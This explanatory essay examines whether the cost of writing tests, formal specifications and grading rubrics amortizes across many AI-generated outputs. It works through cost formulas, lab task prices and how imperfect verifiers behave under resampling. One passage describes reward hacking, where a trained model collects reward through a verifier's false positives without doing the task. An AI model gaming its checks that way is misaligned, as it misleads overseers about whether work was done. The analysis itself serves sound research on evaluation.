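# Whether specification cost amortizes across many generated outputs

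## What a specification is and what it means to reuse one

A specification is a written standard for judging whether an output is acceptable. Software developers have long written specifications as test suites or as formal statements of what a program must do, and people who train and evaluate AI systems often write them as grading rubrics. Writing a specification can take as much work as the task itself. But if one specification is used to check a thousand outputs, each output accounts for only a thousandth of that work. Spreading a one-time effort over many uses in this way is called amortization. Researchers and engineers disagree about how far it works for the outputs of AI models, because both the tasks and the models change.

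### Three specifications for one task

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that sorts a list of numbers from smallest to largest. Test cases are one way to specify it.

```
sort([3, 1, 2])  ->  [1, 2, 3]
sort([5, -1])    ->  [-1, 5]
sort([])         ->  []
```

A formal specification covers every possible list instead of three. Here it is a postcondition, which must hold whenever the function finishes. For input *a* and output *b*, it requires that no number in *b* is larger than the one after it and that every number occurs in *b* exactly as often as in *a*. A rubric can cover what the tests and the postcondition leave out, such as whether a colleague could read the code. It might award two points if the variable names describe what the variables hold, one if no loop is nested more than two levels deep, and one if a comment explains the choice of algorithm.

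The generator is whatever produces the outputs, here a language model, and each output submitted for checking is a candidate. The verifier is the procedure that applies the specification to a candidate and returns a verdict or a score. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the verifier as a function V(x, r) that takes a problem x and a response r and returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject. The procedure depends on the kind of specification. For the test cases, a program runs the candidate on three lists and compares the results. For the postcondition, a proof checker can confirm a proof that the candidate meets it on every list. For the rubric, a person or a second language model reads the code and awards the points. A model's scores can shift with the rubric's wording and layout, which is why *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*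 (2026) calls rubrics used this way "prompted specifications".

A verifier can accept a wrong candidate (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). A function that sorts the list but drops repeated numbers passes all three tests above, because none of the test lists contains a repeat. A function that sorts the original list in place and returns nothing is a fair answer to the request as worded, but it fails all three tests.

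Whether it is worse to accept a bad output or reject a good one depends on how the verdicts will be used. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) aims to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping the false negative rate, Pr[reject | valid], below a small tolerance τ. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team considers filtering candidate training examples. Keeping many bad candidates is harmful whatever the size of the pool, while losing some good ones matters mainly when the pool is small.

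Much of the demand for specifications comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that improves a model using scores on its own attempts. The model being trained, called the policy, makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and the verifier gives each one a score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. False positives from the verifier therefore reinforce wrong behavior, and false negatives penalize correct behavior. Chris Barber and JS Denain, who surveyed the training-task industry for the research organization Epoch AI, add that some common algorithms work by comparing attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt passes or every attempt fails.

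### Whether the specification already contains the work

A sudoku takes far longer to solve than to check, but its rules fit in two sentences that somebody wrote long ago. For most tasks, nobody has written the rules down, and the objection is that writing them down completely may be most of the work. On this view, checking only looks easy because the comparison leaves out the effort of writing the rules.

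The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez argued along these lines in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post on the blog Haskell for All. The post's example is Symphony, an OpenAI tool for coordinating coding agents. OpenAI publishes it with a specification document and invites readers to have an agent build the tool from that document in any programming language. The document lists data fields one by one, gives the formula for the delay between retries, and in places is pseudocode. It is a sixth as long as the implementation that OpenAI supplies. Gonzalez asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build Symphony in Haskell. The result had several bugs, and on a trivial sample job the agent it was meant to coordinate kept running without making progress. This is limited evidence, because it is one trial in a less common language, but the specification was not sufficient in that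 trial, and closing the gaps would make it longer than a sixth of the implementation.

Formal specifications attract the same complaint. According to *The Specification Spectrum*, a page hosted by Imperial College London's computing department, the full formal specification of a messy real-world application is often harder to write than the application and takes longer. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, attributes the difficulty to the "intent gap" between what people ask for informally and what a program precisely does. Somebody has to close that gap by deciding what they want, whether a person or a machine then writes the code.

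Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal methods, argues in *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* that the slogan in Gonzalez's title is wrong as stated, because a specification corresponds to a set of possible programs and code is only one of them. For example, a request for a tool that converts miles to kilometers leaves open whether to build a web page or a script, and whether to multiply by 1.6 or 1.609. The request is still sufficient if the person asking would be happy with any reasonable version.

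Sorting supports Wayne's position because dozens of algorithms satisfy the postcondition above, which contains none of their detail. Symphony is a harder case for him because its specification fixes field names and retry delays that another designer might have left open. The objection is strongest when few implementations are acceptable.

The size of the code is a poor guide to how hard it will be to specify. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a study of language models that fix real software issues and prove the fixes correct, compares four specifications of the same one-line fix. A specification that described only the object being changed took 3.5 seconds to verify. One that also described the handle to the object, the entitlement to use it and both exits from the operation took 19.9 seconds. The difference is only seconds of machine time, but according to the paper, a specification that models more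 is also harder to write. The extra effort also makes the specification harder to game.

In the best-known reply, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei (2025) accepts that the work has to happen but argues that people can make a task easier to check by doing it beforehand, or "front-loading some research about the task". Anyone with an answer key can check a proposed answer to a competition mathematics problem at a glance. A programming site such as LeetCode can judge any submission quickly if its tests cover enough cases, although reading the code for errors would be tedious. Wei also gives a case where preparation helps only partly. A list of famous Dutch soccer players speeds up the checking of answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but some correct answers will not be on it.

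If Wei is right, the objection is wrong to compare the cost of a specification with the cost of one solution. The specification may check thousands of solutions, so the outcome depends on how its fixed cost is spread across them. Wei does not estimate that fixed cost. The essay lists five properties that make a task easy to train on, all of which describe a check that already exists: agreement about what is correct, fast checks, many checks at once, little noise, and a continuous score.

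The answer key is also a special case, because it makes checking trivial for a problem somebody has already solved. That suits an exam or a training run, where the aim is a better student or model, but someone who wants the answer itself doesn't need candidates once the key exists. Tests and postconditions can avoid this difficulty, since a person can write the ones above without knowing any sorting algorithm.

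The counterargument to Wei is that new tasks need their own specifications. *Veritas* (2026) presents a system for generating verifiers, because tasks collected from real-world use come without them and the text of a task omits part of what a verifier must check. For example, an agent that handles a refund must also get confirmation beforehand and report afterwards, but those requirements are in the domain's policy rather than in the request.

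Requirements can also change. If the sorting function must now put the largest number first, two of the three test cases above reject every correct candidate. For formal specifications, *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) lists the significant additional cost of every change in requirements as one reason formal verification has stayed rare for sixty years.

Optimizing against the check creates work even when the task stays the same. A policy trained against a fixed verifier can learn to collect reward through the verifier's false positives without doing the task, a problem called reward hacking. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward function can remain effective as the policy grows more capable, so the verifier has to develop along with it. The team bases this on its experience training coding models. A test suite should be less exposed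 to this problem if it only screens finished outputs from a model that never trained on it.

### Reuse over candidates, over tasks and over time

A specification can be reused across many candidate answers to one task, across many tasks, or over time as models change. Wei and the critics are partly discussing different kinds of reuse. Wei's examples each have one problem and many proposed answers, whereas the critics are mostly concerned with the next problem or the next model. Evidence that a specification is worth the effort for one kind of reuse does not establish that it is worth the effort for another.

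Reuse over candidates is the easiest kind to find. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume 64 attempts at each task in a single training run, the number used to train DeepSeek-R1. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that builds a rubric and a set of code checks once for each prompt and applies them to every rollout. Outside training, *All You Need is Specs?* (2026) announces whenwords, a library for turning timestamps into phrases like "3 hours ago". The library consists of a description and tests, with no code, and its author has tried it in seven programming languages. People can use each of those seven versions, whereas rollouts mainly serve to adjust the model.

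None of this reduces the work of specifying the next task. In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) train models for open-ended writing and keep each rubric fixed across all responses to its prompt, which, they write, "amortizes construction over repeated scoring". This spreads the work of building a rubric over the responses to one prompt, but not over different prompts, because they built a separate rubric for each of their 19,000 prompts.

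Specifications that do serve many tasks tend to cover little of each. The readability rubric for the sorting function would suit almost any other function because it contains nothing about sorting. *Specifications Don't Exist*, by Galois, a company that works on formal verification, gives a much larger-scale example in the Rust programming language's borrow checker, which holds every safe Rust program to the specification that it will cause no memory errors. Nobody has to rewrite that specification for a new program, but a program can satisfy it and still compute the wrong thing. *ActReview* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews, tests a fixed rubric that all instances of the task share. The paper describes the rubric as capturing general requirements without adapting to the weakness under discussion or the evidence in the manuscript.

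Tasks can share other equipment without sharing a specification. Barber and Denain report that a single simulated application, such as a copy of Excel, might support hundreds of training tasks, but each task still comes with its own grader. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* describes a project in which one person directed a fleet of AI models that produced machine-checked proofs, with 2,087 commits to the code base in 37 days. The same small checker handled the proofs throughout, and by the project's own accounting no incorrect proof reached the record. The person focused on the statements and the design, which is where the errors turned up. Although the checker could be reused without limit, a human was still needed to get the statements right.

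Reuse over time means keeping the task and the specification while the models change. Erdil and colleagues assume that a lab uses each task about five times across research and production runs. They call the figure conservative, but they give no data for it, and their company, Mechanize, builds such tasks. A remark in Barber and Denain's interviews suggests that reuse may be more limited, because a lab might discard a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time. The specification is still correct at that point, but the lab has less to gain from training on it.

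A verifier's accuracy can also depend on the generator. Zhou and colleagues had 15 language models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and found that the verifiers caught a much smaller share of the wrong answers when a stronger model had written them. Those verifiers worked without reference answers, so the result does not directly apply to test suites. But a false positive rate measured on one model's candidates may be too low for its successor's.

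## How the cost divides among outputs

A single formula can describe all three kinds of reuse. Suppose a lab writes specifications for *k* tasks and checks *n* candidates on each over the task's lifetime, including candidates from later models. The shared cost *S* covers work done once for the whole family of tasks, such as writing a general rubric or building a simulated application. The per-task cost *f* covers work specific to each task, such as writing its tests, and each check costs *c*. The lab spends *S* + *kf* + *knc* in total, which it can average over candidates or over tasks.

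```
cost per candidate  =  S/(kn)  +  f/n  +  c
cost per task       =  S/k     +  f    +  nc
```

As the number of tasks grows, the shared cost per output approaches zero in both averages. Generating more candidates for each task also shrinks the contribution of the per-task cost *f*, but only to the average cost per candidate (the upper line). The average cost per task includes all of *f*, however large *k* and *n* become.

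This example uses invented numbers, with *S* = $50,000, *f* = $500, *c* = $0.10, *n* = 320 and *k* = 1,000. Each task costs $50 in shared work, $500 in task-specific work and $32 in checks. The total is $582 per task, or about $1.82 for each of its 320 candidates. The other rows of the table change either the number of tasks or the number of candidates.

| Tasks (*k*) | Candidates per task (*n*) | Cost per task | Cost per candidate |
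|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 320 | $5,532 | $17.29 |
| 1,000 | 320 | $582 | $1.82 |
| 100,000 | 320 | $532.50 | $1.66 |
| 1,000 | 3,200 | $870 | $0.27 |

Going from 1,000 tasks to 100,000 lowers the cost per task by less than a tenth, because the shared cost per task was already small. Generating ten times as many candidates cuts the cost of each by 85 percent but raises the cost per task by half because of the additional checks. Wei's argument is about *f*/*n* and his critics' is about *f*, so both can be right about the same project.

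### Upkeep and wrong verdicts

The formula so far omits the upkeep of specifications and the losses from wrong verdicts. Let *U* be the upkeep on the shared part and *u* the average upkeep on one task's own specification. Wrong verdicts add an expected loss *L* per candidate, which depends on how many candidates are correct and how often the verifier errs.

```
L  =  (share wrong)   x (false positive rate) x (loss from accepting a wrong one)
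    + (share correct) x (false negative rate) x (loss from rejecting a correct one)

cost per task  =  (S + U)/k  +  f + u  +  n(c + L)
```

To continue the invented example, suppose the shared part needs $20,000 of upkeep and one task in five needs a $300 repair, so *u* is $60. Suppose also that 30 percent of candidates are correct, and that the verifier accepts 2 percent of the wrong ones and rejects 5 percent of the correct ones. If each wrong acceptance loses $5 and each wrong rejection loses $1, the expected loss is 8.5 cents per candidate. The cost per task rises from $582 to $689, and the cost per candidate rises to $2.15.

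Upkeep amortizes only if its amount does not depend on how much the lab uses the specification. If every 320 rollouts uncovered a new exploit that took $300 to fix, upkeep would add about 94 cents to each rollout, however many the lab ran. Losses from wrong verdicts also grow with use, and they depend on what happens to accepted candidates. If a firm used every accepted candidate, and each wrong one cost it $1,000 instead of $5, the expected loss would be about $14 per candidate, several times all the other costs combined.

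A better specification costs more to write and produces fewer wrong verdicts, so *L* tends to fall as *f* rises. Spending another $100 on a task with 320 candidates pays off if it reduces the expected loss by at least 31 cents per candidate. With 3,200 candidates, a reduction of about 3 cents is enough. Heavier reuse can therefore justify a more expensive specification, and the extra spending offsets some of the fall in *f*/*n*.

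### Candidates, delivered outputs and rollouts

Whether to average the cost over all the candidates or only the ones used depends on what the candidates are for. If a company generates 1,000 candidate programs and uses one, the whole cost of the task belongs to that one program. At the invented prices, leaving out upkeep and losses, each candidate would cost 65 cents, but the program the company uses would cost $650, or $1,300 if only half of its tasks produced a usable program. Generating more candidates may be worthwhile because it raises the chance of finding a good one, but it does not spread the specification's cost over more programs that the company can use. The cost is spread when one specification has several useful outputs, like the one for whenwords with its versions in seven languages.

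In training, even a failed rollout can be useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with Group Relative Policy Optimization, one of the algorithms that compare attempts at the same task. The comparison yields an "advantage", a number that determines how strongly, and in which direction, training pushes the model. DeepSeek defines it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) as follows, for a rollout with reward *r*:

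```
advantage  =  (r - average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)
```

If 4 of 16 rollouts pass, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each pass has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58, so all 16 rollouts affect the model, whereas none would if all 16 had failed.

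A hard task can waste many rollouts in this way. When a model succeeds on 2 percent of its attempts, 72 percent of groups of 16 contain no successes, as do 27 percent of groups of 64. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. For training, then, it is fairer to divide the specification cost by the number of rollouts in groups with mixed results, which may be much smaller than the number the lab pays to generate.

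SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that labs also keep records of earlier rollouts and reuse them in other stages of training. But the lab's goal is a better model, and the cost per rollout does not show whether the improvement was worth the money. It is most useful for comparing spending on specifications with spending on compute, which also rises with each rollout.

### What labs pay for a training task

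The best available prices come from Barber and Denain's interviews with 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build training tasks, published in January 2026. Several interviewees said a task costs $200 to $2,000. Especially complex software engineering tasks can reach $20,000, but rarely do. The buyer gets a prompt and a grader, so the price covers somewhat more than the specification. It also includes the seller's profit and has to cover repairs made before the sale. One founder described "many many iterations to check against reward hacking".

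The shared cost *S* includes the price of the environment in which a model works, such as a copy of a website. Barber and Denain cite about $20,000 for a website copy, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product like the messaging application Slack. If each supported 200 tasks, the first would add $100 per task and the second $1,500. Each task's share of *S* can therefore be as large as the per-task cost, even with hundreds of tasks. Many coding environments contain only one task, so their cost is not shared.

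Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, describes a more demanding situation, in which trainers have to build a highly specialized environment for every task. The sources may differ partly in vocabulary. The article's example is navigating banking websites, which involves many separate sequences of steps. Barber and Denain would probably count this as one environment with many tasks.

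A lab can spread the price of an environment over several generations of models. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies while developing ChatGPT Agent, and describes such environments as one-time purchases that labs reuse for future models. Sellers can also spread their costs over several customers. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an investigation of American companies that sell training data to Chinese labs, reports that selling a finished product to another customer costs practically nothing. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A seller that otherwise expected four or five buyers would charge about that much, so the higher price may make up for the sales it gives up.

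Erdil and colleagues assume that a task is used in five runs with 64 attempts each, or 320 rollouts in total. Dividing the task price by 320 gives a specification cost of $0.63 to $6.25 per rollout. They put compute at $7.50 per rollout, which comes to $480 per run and $2,400 over the life of the task. On these figures, even a $2,000 task costs less than the compute a lab spends on it. Mechanize sells such tasks, so it benefits if labs conclude that they should pay more for them.

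The number of rollouts is uncertain because Erdil and colleagues say DeepSeek-R1 was trained with a group size of 64, while DeepSeek's own paper reports 16 outputs per question. With 16 rollouts per use and five uses, the same task would cost between $2.50 and $25 per rollout.

The price of a rollout is even more doubtful. The $7.50 is 500,000 tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, multiplied by $15 per million, the price developers then paid for output from xAI's Grok 4. When Erdil and colleagues wrote in August 2025, models were producing about 100,000 tokens on advanced tasks in their experience, and they assumed another year of fivefold growth to reach 500,000. At 100,000 tokens, a rollout costs $1.50 and the lifetime compute for a task costs $480. That $480 is the basis for their claim that labs should not spend much less than $500 per task at the prices of the time.

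These estimates use the price to customers because a lab could have sold the computing capacity instead of training with it. That price is a fair measure of the cost if customers would have bought the capacity. Otherwise, the cost is what the lab pays to run its hardware, which should be lower because the customer price normally includes a margin.

An estimate on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, is much lower. It is based on 100 to 1,000 long rollouts on a hard software task at $0.10 to $1 each, for a total of $10 to $1,000. At those prices, 320 rollouts would take $32 to $320 of compute, and many tasks would cost more than the compute spent on them. One reader replied that the total was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred, because a lab might run 100 training steps with about 100 rollouts in each. But those 10,000 rollouts would all be on one task only if the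 lab trained on that task at every step.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero model, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts each time a question came up. The run made 1.6 passes through the training questions, so each question got about 26 rollouts on average. It used 512 Nvidia H800 processors for about 198 hours, or a little over a minute of processor time per rollout. If a processor costs $2 an hour to rent, that is about 4 cents per rollout and a dollar per question.

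DeepSeek's questions were in areas such as mathematics and competitive programming, which need far less computation than a long job in a simulated workplace, so they do not refute the $7.50 estimate for the tasks Mechanize sells. But a $200 specification would have cost about 200 times as much as the compute for one of these questions. DeepSeek could use final answers and predefined test cases instead.

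### Whether task spending rises with compute

Erdil and colleagues use their estimate to argue that labs should spend more on each task as compute spending rises. They consider data and compute complementary, so a shortage of either wastes much of the other. A lab about to spend $2,400 of compute on a task gains little by paying only $100 for the task if the model learns less from the cheaper one. They predict that spending per task on data and compute will rise in proportion.

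If they are right, a central assumption of amortization fails. The average falls with use only because the cost being divided stays the same. If the lab instead always sets *f* equal to its compute spending on the task, and compute is $7.50 per rollout, then *f* is 7.5*n* dollars. Dividing by *n* leaves $7.50 per rollout, whether there are 320 rollouts or 320,000. A different fixed ratio would change that amount, but it would still be the same for any number of rollouts, and specifications would take a constant share of the lab's spending on tasks and compute.

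The trade-off between *f* and *L* supports part of this argument, because a given improvement is more valuable when it is used more. But this does not mean spending should rise in proportion to use. Once a test suite catches nearly every wrong candidate, another $1,000 may improve it very little. Erdil and colleagues give a reason to spend more, but they do not establish how much more, because they do not measure how much more a model learns from an expensive task than from a cheap one.

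They also forecast that labs would probably pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year of August 2025. Five months later, most of the prices Barber and Denain heard were still at or below $2,000. The evidence on total spending is less clear. Barber and Denain cite a report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection of around $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. These figures suggest that labs spend far less on tasks than on compute, although $1 billion is still substantial. The comparison is rough because it involves two companies and includes compute for work other than reinforcement learning.

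The cost model also treats *f* as the same for every task, but *f* may rise as a lab orders more tasks. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than managing them and controlling the quality of their work. A company that doubles its output of tasks may therefore need more than twice as much supervision.

Whether a lab needs more tasks depends on how far it can get by generating more rollouts on the ones it has. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied this with about 120,000 hours of processor time and three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured compute by the total number of rollouts, which is the product of problems per batch, rollouts per problem and training updates. They varied all three and looked for the combination that gave the best results on held-out problems.

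The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the compute budget and then leveled off. On 6,000 problems that the starting model solved 30 to 60 percent of the time, it leveled off at 512, although the experiments went up to 2,048. On harder problems it leveled off earlier, and 512 rollouts gave worse final results than a smaller number. Much of the compute then went to problems that gave the model little or no signal.

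These are rollouts in a single update, whereas *n* in the cost model counts rollouts over a task's lifetime. For a fixed set of problems, the lifetime count is the total number of rollouts divided by the number of problems, so it rises with the budget however the lab arranges its updates. Cheng and colleagues add that larger groups are a productive way to use a larger budget, up to a point. Up to that point, the same specifications serve more rollouts and *f*/*n* falls.

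Past that point, the size of the problem set matters. When Cheng and colleagues cut the set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best number of rollouts per problem stopped rising at 256. At 512, the model overfit, doing worse on new problems as it adapted to the ones it was training on. A lab in this position can still lower its specification cost per rollout by running more rollouts, but the extra ones no longer improve the model. To improve it further, the lab needs more problems, each of which adds another *f*. This result is consistent with the view of Erdil and colleagues that compute and data are complementary. It does not test their claim about price, because Cheng and colleagues varied the number of problems but not the amount spent specifying each one.

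*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) is an extreme case of reuse because it trains on a single problem. The longest runs were set to last 2,000 updates, unless the model's performance dropped significantly first. Even with only 16 rollouts per update, a full run would check 32,000 rollouts against one answer, and a $500 specification would cost less than 2 cents per rollout. But the researchers saved a copy of the model every 20 updates and by default reported the one with the best average score on six benchmarks, so choosing that copy depended on the answers to many other problems.

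### How many uses repay a shared specification

A lab that must keep adding tasks can still save by moving work from *f* into *S*, that is, by writing something general enough to serve many tasks. Generality also has a cost, which software engineers tried to estimate decades ago for reusable program components. Frakes and Terry, in *Software Reuse* (1996), survey these estimates and note that requirements documents and system specifications can be reused as well as code. They also warn that nobody had used data to derive or validate the cost-benefit models.

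Gaffney and Durek's 1989 model uses two ratios. *E* is the cost of writing a reusable component relative to the cost of an ordinary one, and *b* is the cost of fitting an existing component into a new product relative to writing it from scratch. After *N* uses, the average cost per use is *b* + *E*/*N*, where 1 is the cost of writing the component from scratch. Reuse therefore saves money once *N* exceeds *E*/(1 − *b*).

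IBM put *E* at 1.5 and *b* at 0.2, so a reusable component would pay for itself by the second use. On a large air traffic control project for the US Federal Aviation Administration, developing for reuse often cost twice as much as developing for a single use. With the same *b*, that raises the break-even point to three uses. Managers at Toshiba also thought a component would be profitable if reused at least three times.

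More complex components needed more reuses to recover their cost. Favaro studied a project in the Ada programming language in 1991 and found that simple structures such as stacks and lists recovered their cost after two reuses, while a graph component needed about five. The most complex component needed thirteen, and making it general had more than doubled its cost. These numbers are much smaller than the 320 rollouts in Mechanize's estimate, but each reuse is in a new product with its own requirements, so it corresponds to a new task rather than another candidate for the same task.

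The fitting cost *b* therefore corresponds to *f*, and it remains however often a component is reused. Gaffney and Durek estimated *b* at 0.85 when developers reuse only the source code and must repeat the requirements, design and testing, and at 0.08 when they also reuse the requirements and design and repeat only the testing. With IBM's figure of 1.5 for *E*, a component takes ten uses to break even if its requirements and design must be redone each time, and two if they can be reused.

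## Checking many candidates with one imperfect test suite

Someone with a test suite for a task can reuse it by sampling candidates from a model until one passes, which researchers call resampling or repeated sampling. In the simplest case, the model has never trained against the tests, so training has not taught it to exploit their gaps. Even then, the suite's false positives, meaning incorrect candidates that pass, limit how reliable the accepted candidate can be, and drawing more candidates does not raise that limit.

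### The chance that an accepted candidate is correct

Let *p* be the probability that a candidate is correct and *q* the false positive rate, which is the probability that a wrong candidate passes. Suppose for now that every correct candidate passes. On any draw, the suite accepts a correct candidate with probability *p* and a wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)*q*. Otherwise it rejects the candidate, and the next draw starts from the same position. The accepted candidate is therefore correct with this probability:

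```
P(correct | accepted)  =  p / (p + (1 - p)q)
```

The probability that an accepted candidate is correct does not depend on the number of draws. Suppose a suite passes every correct candidate and 5 percent of wrong ones. If the generator is right 20 percent of the time, an accepted candidate is correct with probability 0.2/0.24, or about 83 percent. If the generator is right only 2 percent of the time, that probability falls to 0.02/0.069, or about 29 percent. At the 2 percent rate, ten draws produce an accepted candidate about half the time and a hundred draws almost always do, but about 71 percent of accepted candidates are wrong either way.

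The formula also shows how strict a suite must be for a given generator. For 95 percent of accepted candidates to be correct, the suite can pass at most 1.3 percent of wrong candidates when *p* is 0.2, and about 0.1 percent when *p* is 0.02. A cheap, weak generator needs a much stricter, and usually more expensive, specification.

The formula assumes that the draws are independent and that *p* and *q* are the same for every draw. A test normally gives the same result each time it runs on the same program, so *q* depends on the generator's mistakes as well as on the tests. If a model's only mistake is to drop repeated numbers, every wrong candidate passes the three sorting tests from earlier and *q* is 1, whereas *q* is 0 if its only mistake is to sort in the wrong direction.

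Both probabilities also vary between tasks, and averaging them before applying the formula gives the wrong answer. Suppose *q* is always 0.05, but *p* is 0.2 on half the tasks and 0.02 on the other half. If we draw candidates for each task until one passes, the accepted candidate is correct 83 percent of the time on the first half and 29 percent on the second, an average of 56 percent. Putting the average *p* of 0.11 into the formula would give 71 percent.

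False negatives make matters worse. If the suite passes a correct candidate with probability *c*, the formula becomes

```
P(correct | accepted)  =  pc / (pc + (1 - p)q)
```

With *c* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.05, the accepted candidate is correct 71 percent of the time when *p* is 0.2, and 17 percent of the time when *p* is 0.02. Each correct candidate that the suite rejects gives a wrong one another chance to pass. False negatives therefore make the accepted candidate less likely to be correct unless *q* is zero, as with a proof checker applied to the right statement, in which case they only increase the number of draws.

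### Why the best number of attempts can be small

Early results made repeated sampling look promising. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a language model up to 250 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub. The model solved 15.9 percent of the issues with one attempt and 56 percent with 250, when the best single-attempt system solved 43 percent. Resampling could also save money, since five attempts per issue with this model solved 29.6 percent for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 24 percent for $39.

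In these results, an issue counts as solved if any candidate passed the project's tests. When the same tests both select and score a candidate, every false positive counts as a success.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, avoided this by using two test suites for each task. The tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, collections of short programming exercises that each come with a few tests, and the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more. The researchers used the original tests as the verifier and counted a candidate as correct only if it also passed the extended ones. They drew at least 200 candidates per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

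One of the false positives came from Code Llama 7B, a small coding model. Asked to sort a string of number words, it wrote a function that loses repeated words, and that function passed the original tests. Another model's function, meant to return only the positive numbers in a list, also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests for that task contained only whole numbers.

The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its accepted candidates that were wrong. The relationship was nearly linear across several model families. For some of the weaker models, even the accepted candidates were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could match GPT-4o's accuracy. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile code. The formula predicts part of the pattern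 without that explanation, because a lower *p* raises the share of accepted candidates that are wrong even if *q* is the same for every model.

They then penalized false positives. A correct solution earned 1 point, an accepted wrong one lost between 0 and 8 points, and a task where nothing passed earned nothing. Computation carried no penalty. When a false positive lost 4 points, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. In many other settings the best limit was below ten, and in some it was zero, meaning the model was not worth using.

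The limit is this low, even though the formula gives the same reliability for every draw, because tasks differ in difficulty. A model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so those still unsolved after many attempts are mostly hard ones, where a passing candidate is more likely to be a false positive.

Stroebl and colleagues also give a simple mathematical model of this, with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. 58 percent of tasks are easy, with *p* = 0.87, and 42 percent are hard, with *p* = 0.13. The tests pass every correct candidate and a quarter of the wrong ones. The following figures are calculated from these values.

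| Attempt | Chance that a task still unsolved is hard | Chance that a candidate accepted on this attempt is correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 84% |
| Second | 83% | 58% |
| Third | 97% | 42% |
| After many | nearly 100% | 37% |

If the harm from a false positive equals the benefit of a correct solution, an attempt is worthwhile only when an accepted candidate is more likely right than wrong, so the user should stop after two attempts. If the harm is four times the benefit, an accepted candidate must be correct at least 80 percent of the time, and only the first attempt meets that threshold. If the harm is ten times the benefit, even the first attempt is not worthwhile.

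The exact limits should not carry over to other models and tasks, because the exercises are short and the models date from 2024 or before. The limit was also higher for the Code Llama and Command families, whose false positives rose more slowly with the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the slower rise, and they do not estimate what a false positive costs in any real deployment. The mechanism is more general, since it requires only that tasks vary in difficulty and that some wrong candidates pass.

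A lower *f*/*n* can be a poor reason to draw more candidates. The cost per candidate keeps falling after the fifth attempt, but the expected value of the result may be falling too. A long run of rejections also suggests that the task is hard for this generator, so a candidate that finally passes should be checked more closely than one that passed on the first attempt.

### When the verifier is itself a language model

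Later work has extended the analysis from test suites to models that judge answers, called verifiers. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks, including Sudoku, mathematics and factual questions. They note that with unlimited resampling, the accuracy of the accepted answer approaches the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. They define "verifier gain" as this precision minus the generator's accuracy on a single attempt. In the example with *q* = 0.05, the gain is 63 percentage points when *p* is 0.2 and 27 when *p* is 0.02.

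Lu and colleagues tested the measure by pairing each of 12 models as generator with each of the same 12 as verifier, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement, and predicted it better with ten attempts than with three. A developer can therefore use one round of verdicts on answers whose correctness is known to estimate the benefit of resampling before running many more rounds.

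They also found that a verifier is more likely to accept a wrong answer if it resembles what the verifier would have written. Verifiers from a different model family improved the results more than the generator itself or closely related models did. The gains were larger for Sudoku, logic and mathematics than for factual questions, where checking an answer takes nearly the same knowledge as giving it. A false positive rate therefore depends on the combination of generator, verifier and type of task.

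The earlier finding of Zhou and colleagues, that model verifiers miss more of a stronger generator's mistakes, is compatible with the finding of Stroebl and colleagues that weak models are riskier to resample, because the two studies measured different things. Suppose a stronger generator raises *p* from 0.2 to 0.8, but its mistakes are subtler and *q* rises from 0.05 to 0.2. The verifier now misses four times the share of wrong answers, yet 95 percent of the accepted answers are correct, up from 83 percent.

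### A flaw that every output shares

When one test suite checks a thousand programs, it can miss the same fault in all of them. If it has no test for repeated numbers, for example, all thousand may drop repeated numbers. A thousand reviewers checking one program each would each miss something, but not all the same thing. The expected number of faulty programs could be equal in the two cases, but with the shared suite the faults can all appear at once and in the same circumstances, and comparing two accepted programs may not reveal them.

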